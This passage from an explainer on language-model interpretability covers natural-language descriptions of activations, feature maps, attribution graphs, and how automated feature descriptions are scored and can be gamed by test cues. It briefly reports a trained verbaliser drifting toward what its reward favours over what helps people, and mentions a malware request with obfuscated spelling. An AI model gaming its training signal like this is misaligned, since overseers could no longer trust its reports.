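Bazzani and Mossing followed their NLAs through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All their evaluation scores rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's era, and less often mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had solved without writing out its reasoning. Reconstruction improved throughout. One possible reason for the decline in the descriptions is that the verbaliser has limited space, and replaces information useful to people with details that help the reconstructor more.

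They also added a reward for claims that a judge model rated true and a penalty for those it rated false. Using both throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using them only for 50 extra rounds at the end made the descriptions substantially more accurate. The judge could only assess claims that the text confirmed or contradicted, so this training does not directly correct false claims about the model's own reasoning.

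## How can thousands of features be shown at once?

Feature pages and optimised prompts deal with one latent at a time, but a model can have millions. One set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 426,000 in all. Spending a minute on each page would take about 7,100 hours. Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million latents, about 12 million of which still fired. They call exploring so many latents an important open problem.

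A reader needs to find the latents relevant to a question and see how they relate to each other. Feature maps place similar latents close together, search tools let the reader look up latents by concept, and attribution graphs show only the latents that contribute to one prediction.

### How to draw a feature map

1. Represent each latent by a vector. This can be its output direction or an embedding of its description. An embedding model turns texts into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
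2. Compare the vectors, usually by cosine similarity. The French and cooking directions from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), have a similarity of 0.48.
3. Project the vectors onto a plane, usually with an algorithm called UMAP. It finds each latent's nearest neighbours, then moves the points around until neighbours are close together and other points are further apart.
4. Group the latents by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every latent on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Stopping early gives many narrow clusters, and stopping late gives a few broad ones.
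5. Name each cluster, for example by having a language model summarise its descriptions.

Hussein and colleagues published such a map in October 2025 on the website of PAIR, a Google research group. It shows the 16,384 latents of one Gemma Scope SAE, coloured by cluster. A language model named the clusters. Readers can search for a word or point at a latent to see its label. Many of the latents concern programming, which Hussein and colleagues think reflects the training data.

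A large region on a map contains many latents, but they may rarely fire or have little effect on the output. The number of latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million, two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. A map can also lack latents for things the model can name. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

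The vector chosen in step 1 determines what it means for two latents to be close on the map. Nearby latents have similar effects on the residual stream if the map uses output directions, and similar descriptions if it uses descriptions, in which case a wrong description puts a latent in the wrong place.

Templeton and colleagues used output directions to explore the latents around the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The closest included latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye were further still. Around a latent for immunology, latents for legal and social immunity formed a separate cluster. These examples suggest that similar directions often have related meanings, though the researchers chose the examples by hand.

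### What a flat map distorts

Four latents with perpendicular directions are all equally far apart. No flat map can show this, because at most three points in a plane can be equally far from each other. If the map places the four in a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a map of its latents has to distort many more distances.

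UMAP gives priority to close neighbours, which leads to several problems:

- The distance between two clusters says little about how different they are.
- Unrelated latents can end up side by side.
- Latents with very similar directions can end up far apart.
- With thousands of points, some cover others, so a reader may miss them.

Readers should therefore check an interesting pair of neighbours by calculating the similarity of their original vectors.

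### Showing fewer latents

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues propose showing only the latents related to a chosen list of concepts. One of their lists has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. For each concept, their tool retrieves the latents whose descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept.

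The tool displays these latents on a UMAP map and as a graph built with a method called ball mapper. Ball mapper draws balls of a fixed radius around some of the points until every point is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a point. For example, if the points are at 0, 1, 2 and 6 on a number line and the radius is 1, balls around 0, 2 and 6 cover every point. The balls around 0 and 2 share the point at 1, so a line joins their nodes. The node for the ball around 6 isn't joined to any other.

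This works the same way in thousands of dimensions because it uses only the original distances. The nodes' positions on the screen can still be misleading, but the lines do not depend on them. The radius does affect the lines, and by default the tool shrinks it until no node has more than five latents.

One node of the graph contained three latents about music albums. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours, but UMAP had distorted the distance between them. Another node contained latents for sugar, honey and bees, which connected the food and animal categories.

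Yan and colleagues present only a few such cases and do not measure how often the graph corrects the map. Their selection also depends on the automatic descriptions. A search for "fox", for example, consistently finds latents about Fox News.

### From a concept to a latent

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, present a tool that also lets users check whether a latent matches a concept. It covers the 426,000 Gemma latents counted above and works like this:

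1. The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording.
2. The tool compares an embedding of the query with embeddings of all the latents' descriptions.
3. It recommends a layer by counting how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest latents each layer contains. It ranks the layers by each count and averages the three ranks. A layer that comes second each time (average 2) beats one that comes first, second and sixth (average 3).
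4. The user looks for candidates on a map of that layer's descriptions, where a pin marks the query. Zooming in divides the map into 10, 30 or 90 clusters.
5. For each candidate, the tool plots how strongly passages activate the latent against how well they match its description. A passage with a strong activation and a poor match may reveal something that the description leaves out.
6. The user types new texts to see where the latent fires, then steers the model with it.

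One user searched for "plant" and found a latent in layer 4 described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The plot in step 5 showed that it also activated strongly on a passage in which "plant" meant a factory, so the latent seemed to respond mainly to the word itself. When the model continued a sentence about a garden, steering with the latent produced more botanical words, so it was also linked to the botanical meaning.

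Another user searched for "superhero" and investigated two neighbouring latents. One fired on superhero names. The other fired on characters from entertainment franchises, such as Harry Potter, but not on Hercules or the Chinese hero Sun Wukong. The map helped the user find this second latent, but the user could not tell from its position that it didn't fire on some heroes, and learned this by testing new texts.

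Twelve computer science students who had taken part in language model research and knew something about SAEs tested ConceptViz. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the latent most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. One student said that relevant and irrelevant latents were not always well separated on the map, and that steering sometimes took several attempts.

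Li and colleagues did not compare the tool with another one or report how many students found a suitable latent. The ratings show that the students liked the tool, but not that it helped them find better latents or work faster.

A search through descriptions will miss a latent whose description is wrong. Neuronpedia also lets users run a text through the model and see which latents fire most strongly. Templeton and colleagues used this approach to check which concepts their dictionaries covered. They ran phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and examined the five strongest latents on the last token. They still relied on descriptions to judge whether those latents were specific to the concept.

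### Attribution graphs

A map shows which latents are similar, but not which ones work together. An attribution graph shows how latents influence each other, and finally the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Add error terms for whatever the reconstruction misses.
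2. Keep the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for this prompt, so that the effects of latents on each other simply add up.
3. Draw a node for each input token, each active latent at each token, each error term and each likely output token.
4. Draw an edge from each node to the later nodes that it affects.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
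6. Group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" and label them.

The strength of the edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the input of $t$. Suppose a "Texas" latent has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" latent, while a "capital" latent has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, for a total of 3.2. If this exceeds the threshold of the "say Austin" latent, it fires.

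This table shows the trade-off in step 5 for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or removed nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.

| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so step 6 is necessary. In another acronym prompt, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three latents as one.

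The graphs leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter next to the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Error terms can also hide the computation. When a request for malware contained garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error terms.

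Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia.

### Why the labels matter

Without labels, an attribution graph is a network of numbered nodes. A wrong label can mislead readers about the computation even if every edge is correct.

Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition exactly by plotting each latent's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One latent fired when the model added a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They had thought from text examples alone that it represented any sum ending in 5, which would also include 7 + 8. The mistake would have hidden a step, because the model combines particular digits before working out the last digit of the sum.

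Looking only at the prompt in the graph can also mislead. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) studied the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". One latent peaked on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On related prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", but consistently just before "capital", so they labelled it "say capital".

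Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that top examples and the logit lens are often too local. They found that the eight preceding tokens explain most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They instead label groups of neurons by the earlier tokens that activate them and the outputs they promote on the prompts under study.

Labelling one graph by hand can take one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe the latents, then group and name them, for about 5 cents per small graph. On 15 graphs, a judge model used the group descriptions to pick out activating texts, with 82% to 84% accuracy for these groups and 82% for human ones. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse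 to show the known steps.

Birardi and Paulo tested labels by intervening in the model. In prompts about each of the 49 states other than Texas, they suppressed the groups labelled with that state's city, name or capital, and amplified the corresponding groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with automatic groups, and for 38 when the Texas groups came from a human-labelled graph. Intervening on random latents never switched the answer to Austin, and intervening on the most influential latents regardless of label did so for at most six states.

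The automatic groups succeeded on 73% of all pairs of states, but on only 19% of pairs in a similar task about painters' first names. A pair counted as a success if any combination of the groups worked, after a search for a suitable intervention strength. Because each intervention changes whole groups, success doesn't show that every latent in a group has the right label.

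## How does a language model describe a feature, and how is the description scored?

A language model writes most of the labels on feature pages, maps and attribution graphs. It reads some of the texts that activate a feature and sums them up in a sentence. To test this description, researchers give it to a judge model and measure how well the judge uses it to predict where the feature fires in other texts.

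### From activating texts to a description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of test texts. The predictions were mostly poor. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.16 between GPT-4's predictions and the real activations for 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data.

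In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues extended the procedure to millions of SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It works like this:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, pick 40 activating examples of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and list their activations.
3. Show the examples to a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) and ask for a short description of the pattern.
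4. Give the description to a judge model along with new texts, some of which activate the latent, and score the judge's predictions. The main tests used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent.

The choice of examples in step 2 can change the description a lot. From the strongest examples of one latent, the describing model produced a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A random sample of the latent's activations also contained "buff" and "Buffy", which led to a broader description and raised a judge's accuracy at recognising activating texts from 74% to 93%. For another latent, the top examples led to a description about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while the random examples led to a vague sentence about prepositions and possession, with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. On average, random examples gave better results than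 top examples.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Here is an invented latent that fires on the word "bank" when it means the edge of a river, with four test texts:

| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| Reeds lined the bank | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| The muddy bank collapsed | 0, 0, 6, 0 |
| The bank raised rates | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| She paid in cash | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose the description is simply "the word 'bank'", which is too broad.

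For simulation, the judge predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the true activations $a_i$ over all tokens of all texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

The judge predicts 10 for each "bank" and 0 for the other 13 tokens. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 113.75 / √(87.75 × 243.75), or 0.78. The main error is the prediction of 10 in the text about interest rates.

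For detection, the judge reads each text without any marks and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. The score is the balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts judged correctly}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts judged correctly}}{\text{all other texts}}\right)$$

Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Our judge answers yes for the first three texts. Its answers are correct for both activating texts and one of the other two, so its score is ½ (1 + ½) = 0.75.

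Fuzzing uses the same formula, but every text has marked tokens, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. In activating texts, the marks are on tokens where the latent fires. In the others, they are on tokens where it doesn't, such as "raised" and "cash". The judge accepts both marked "bank" tokens and rejects the other two, so the score is 1.

The table adds two more descriptions. For "riverside scenes", the judge in the simulation also predicts 10 for "reeds" and "muddy".

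| Description | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" for the edge of a river | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| The word "bank" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Riverside scenes | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

Detection penalises the description that gets the context wrong, and simulation penalises both errors. Fuzzing misses both errors here because none of the misleading marks fell on "bank" in the third text or on a riverside word.

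Scores disagree in similar ways for real latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found one that fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge correctly accepted "is" when it was marked. Without the marks, the description was too vague about the context, so the judge accepted many sentences that do not activate the latent and rejected some that do. Another latent's description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise that a marked web address fitted the description, but could not identify which parts of the address activate the latent.

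### What the scores cost

These are the estimated costs of scoring a description on 100 texts, with Llama 70B as the judge and at 2024 prices:

| Score | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost for 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

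The faster form of simulation needs the judge's probabilities for prompt tokens, which the providers of the best commercial models did not share. Simulation also needs a more capable judge.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 texts, to see which score best matches human opinion. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This comparison may have favoured fuzzing, because the highest rating meant that the description explained the activation of the tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Across 800 descriptions, detection and simulation had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with each other, so the researchers recommend using more than one score.

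Studies also use the same names for somewhat different tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) runs simulation with a prompt for one number per text instead of one per token, and its detection and fuzzing scores are AUCs (the chance that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one). *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant of fuzzing in which the judge sorts documents into bands by how strongly it expects them to activate the latent. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands. Scores from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

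### Why random texts rarely expose a broad description

The example deliberately included the text about interest rates, because a random sample of non-activating texts would contain few mentions of banks of any kind. If only one such text in 100 mentions a bank, the description "the word 'bank'" scores ½ (1 + 0.99), or 0.995, on detection. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that random texts can't show whether a latent fires on a word in general or only in some contexts. They suggest choosing non-activating texts that activate latents with similar directions, which would supply more near misses.

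This weakness also affects comparisons between SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates over 200 SAEs in eight ways, one of which is an interpretability score. A language model describes a latent from a range of examples that activate it. The same model then uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent, given a mixture of random texts and texts that activate it at various strengths. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names GPT-4o-mini as the judge and reports that such scores rarely differ statistically significantly between kinds of SAE. The SAEs may be about equally interpretable, or the task may be too easy to reveal the differences.

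### Sanity checks for the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether scoring formulas can detect bad descriptions. It starts with an imagined unit that activates on pictures of pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures activating the unit that fit the description, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

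| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet" and "dog" the same score, so only IoU ranks "pet" first. Asking people whether a description fits a unit's top examples measures only recall, so it favours descriptions that are too broad.

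They turned this into two tests. Each starts with a correct description and a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if it were too broad. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. The table shows how often this happened for units of real image and language models:

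| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |

Only five of the 18 formulas tested passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The failures matter because detection and fuzzing usually use balanced accuracy or AUC, both of which failed, and because researchers usually calculate simulation scores on a mixture of top and random texts to save money.

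Balanced accuracy fails because features are rare. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 1,000, and its description fits that text and one other. Half the texts that fit the description don't activate the latent, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. But the judge is right about 998 of the 999 non-activating texts, so the balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Switching to F1 would not be enough with a small test set, because a random sample of 100 non-activating texts has only about a 10% chance of including the one that wrongly fits the description. Researchers need either thousands of random texts or deliberately chosen near misses.

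Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the formulas on units whose role they knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier. Correlation was best at giving correct descriptions higher scores than incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1. Its average fell to 0.66 with the mixture of top and random inputs.

### FADE

A single low score doesn't show what is wrong with a description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four measures:

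- Clarity tests whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness tests whether natural texts that fit the description activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.
- Purity tests whether the texts that activate the feature strongly are only those that fit the description.
- Faithfulness tests whether steering with the feature makes the model write more about the described concept. The other three only test what activates the feature.

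Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

$$G = |2P - 1|$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has a higher activation than the text without it. If this is true of 90% of pairs, $G$ is 0.8. Purity is the average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $r_j$ and $p_j$ are the recall and precision when only texts with activations above the $j$-th threshold count as active. Precision here is the share of these texts that fit the description. If texts that don't fit are among those with the highest activations, the precision falls at the strictest thresholds, and so does the sum.

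One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the strongly activating texts contain "belt" and most of the others don't. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will presumably write about clothing, which does not activate the feature. Another feature's description captured the main concept, but purity was low, which showed that the feature also responds to other things.

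A high simulation score does not guarantee purity. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, written by a model trained to achieve high simulation scores. The 10% of descriptions with the highest scores were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average in purity.

They also used the measures to compare ways of writing descriptions for latents from Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the number of activating examples from 5 to 50 raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60. Clarity varied more with the model that wrote the descriptions, from 0.39 for the smallest Llama model to 0.61 for GPT-4o. Descriptions were less clear for an SAE with about 65,000 latents (0.46) than for one with about 16,000 (0.57), perhaps because narrower latents are harder to describe precisely.

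For responsiveness and purity, a judge rates each natural text 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly the concept is present, and texts rated 1 do not count. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes descriptions in a structured language instead of ordinary sentences, uses the same procedure. Dropping the middle rating makes sense because GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on only 45% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 1, compared with 93% of those it had rated 0 and 79% of those it had rated 2. But this also removes borderline texts, which would show most about the limits of a description.

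### Revising a description after counterexamples

A model that only reads activating examples can't find out that its description is too broad, but an agent can, by writing new texts and checking whether the latent fires. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads the ten examples that activate a latent most strongly and writes four possible descriptions. For each description, it writes a test text, measures the latent's activation on it, and either accepts, rejects or revises the description or tries another test.

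Neuronpedia described one latent of Qwen3-4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, so it narrowed the description to "can't". Another latent responds to locks that coordinate threads in computer programs. The agent confirmed that this latent activates on code with these locks in Python, C++ and Java, but not on a sentence about someone locking a door.

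Han and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that GPT-5 wrote in a single attempt using Neuronpedia's method. Generative accuracy measures how reliably texts written from the description activate the latent, and predictive accuracy measures how well the description predicts activations on other texts. These are some of the results:

| Model and layer | Generative accuracy (single attempt → SAGE) | Predictive accuracy (single attempt → SAGE) |
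|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 11 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

Each row covers only ten latents. Generative accuracy improved in all 12 layers tested, usually by much more than predictive accuracy. The larger improvement makes sense because the agent revises its descriptions using nearly the same test that generative accuracy uses. But texts written from a description may activate the latent even if the description covers only part of what activates it.

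Later agents add to this loop. Liu and colleagues' agent saves successful ways of revising a description and reuses them on other latents. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent also checks whether a latent responds to one language or several.

### SAEExplainer

Running an agent on every latent is expensive. *SAEExplainer*, published in June 2026, instead trains a model to write better descriptions at the first attempt. The model receives only the latent's output direction, added to its residual stream at a placeholder token. For Gemma 2 9B, training worked as follows:

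1. Train the model to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions of 10,000 latents.
2. For each of 5,000 other latents, have it write six different descriptions.
3. Have another language model write four short texts from each description. The description's score is the highest activation that any of these texts reaches.
4. Pair the best description with one that scored at least 15% lower, if possible a close competitor, and train the model to prefer the better one.
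5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved model.

One latent of Llama 3.1 8B shows how the descriptions changed. After step 1, the model described it as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from this description activated the latent strongly. After the first round of preference training, the description mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates, and 80% of the texts activated the latent strongly. After the second round, it mentioned the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and all of the texts activated it strongly.

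The main evaluation used 300 new latents per layer. A text counted as a success if it reached at least half of the latent's highest activation on Neuronpedia. This table shows the percentage of successful texts:

| Source of the description | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 21.0 | 33.9 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 18.8 |
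| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 18.6 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 26.6 |

The trained model's descriptions did much better than the ones it first learned from, so the activation feedback improved it beyond what imitation could. However, this test is close to the training signal, which favours SAEExplainer. Its lead over GPT-5 was less consistent on the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, described earlier. GPT-5's descriptions did slightly better on the input test in one of the six layers and on the output test in another. For layer 15 of Llama, SAEExplainer led by 4.7 percentage points on the input test and 6.0 on the output test, but the output difference was not quite statistically significant.

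A small test with people provides more independent evidence. Three annotators read a description and chose which of two similar texts activates the latent, for 50 latents each. Guessing would give 25 correct choices on average. The annotators averaged 43.7 with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default.

The training signal may also make descriptions too narrow. If a latent responds to both ships and trains, a description that mentions only ships can get the highest possible score. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that any evaluation based on generated texts has this bias, because the texts show only what fits the description. SAEExplainer reports results that show signs of it. When the model chose from ten descriptions per latent instead of two, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. The paper suggests that selecting for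 high activations narrowed the meaning.

### Scoring a latent without a description

If a description scores badly, the latent may have no clear meaning, or the describing model may have missed it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) separate these cases in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by testing the latent without a description. In their intruder test, a person or a language model sees five short texts. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it at all. All five texts have marked tokens, but those in the intruder are chosen at random. The latent's score is how often the evaluator identifies the intruder, and guessing gives 20%.

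The two researchers did the test themselves for 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 65% of the time, or 78% with the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though they tended to be somewhat lower. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so the test needs a more capable model.

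Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster version that uses a small embedding model and measures whether activating texts are more similar to each other than to other texts. Its scores were mostly close to chance and correlated at only 0.48 with the human scores, probably because the embeddings depend little on which tokens are marked.

The intruder test measures whether a latent's activating texts have something visible in common, but not whether anyone could say exactly what. The fifth text activates other latents and usually has an unrelated subject. If the other four are about river banks, the evaluator could find the fifth by noticing only that it lacks the word "bank".

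A variant of this test checks whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five texts activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength, and the evaluator has to find it. If the latent only marked a concept as present or absent, the texts would look alike and the evaluator would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. The strongest examples apparently share a pattern that a weak one lacks, while weak examples have too little in common for a strong one to stand out.

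## What can make a description score well for the wrong reason?

A high score should mean that the description helped the judge predict where the latent fires. But the design of a test can give away the answers, and some latents are so simple that almost any description of them scores well. Scores can also depend more on the choice of test texts than on the SAE.

### Guessing from the marks

In October 2026, Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description. The judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description or the words, reached 0.979.

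The rule works because of how Neuronpedia built the tests. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the latent and five that don't. Neuronpedia cut the activating texts to 17 tokens around the highest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token. The program then marked every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, so it nearly always marked the ninth. A non-activating text has no such tokens, so the program chose which positions to mark at random. But it reset the random number generator each time, so it marked the same positions in every non-activating text, and these almost never included the ninth.

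The number of marks also reveals which texts are activating. Non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9, because the program marked only strongly active tokens in activating texts but counted all active tokens to decide how many marks to put in non-activating texts.

Other tests have similar cues:

| Tests | Rule | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
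| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes if the number of marks differs from that in non-activating texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | The same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | Yes if the 25th of 32 tokens is unmarked | 0.978 | Not tested |

The Gemma tests cover only 12 latents. Their texts are longer and the peak activation can be anywhere, so the middle-token rule scores only 0.552, but counting marks still works. Delphi, an open-source program for describing and scoring latents, marks the 25th token in every non-activating text but in only 4.3% of activating ones, so checking that token alone scores ½ (0.957 + 1) = 0.978. In Chen's build, delphi also tested descriptions on 50 texts, 10 of which it had already shown to the describing model. SAEBench shows its texts without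 marks, so these rules can't be used there.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer the version and random seed. If the program had instead chosen new positions for each non-activating text, 3.6 marks would have covered the ninth of 17 tokens about 21% of the time. The middle-token rule would then have scored 0.880 and beaten the judges on 523 of 1,001 runs, which is compatible with chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on the seed.

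### Finding the right text or the right token

In OpenAI's simulation data for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the order of the texts is another cue, because each neuron's file lists the five texts with the highest activations first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere. Over 400 neurons, its average correlation with the true activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue, but the result shows that a predictor can score higher than GPT-4 without information about which tokens activate the neuron.

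A correlation over all tokens rewards both finding the right text and finding the right token within it. One can separate the two:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the true and predicted text averages is $r_b$, and the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting each text's average is $r_w$. The first term is the within-text part and the second is the between-text part.

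The invented latent from the previous section fires on "bank" when it means the edge of a river. If the test has two texts of two tokens each, "muddy bank" and "savings bank", the latent's average activations on them are 4 and 0. The difference between those averages accounts for a third of the variance in activation across the four tokens.

| | "muddy bank" | "savings bank" | Within-text part | Between-text part | Correlation |
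|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activations | 0, 8 | 0, 0 | | | |
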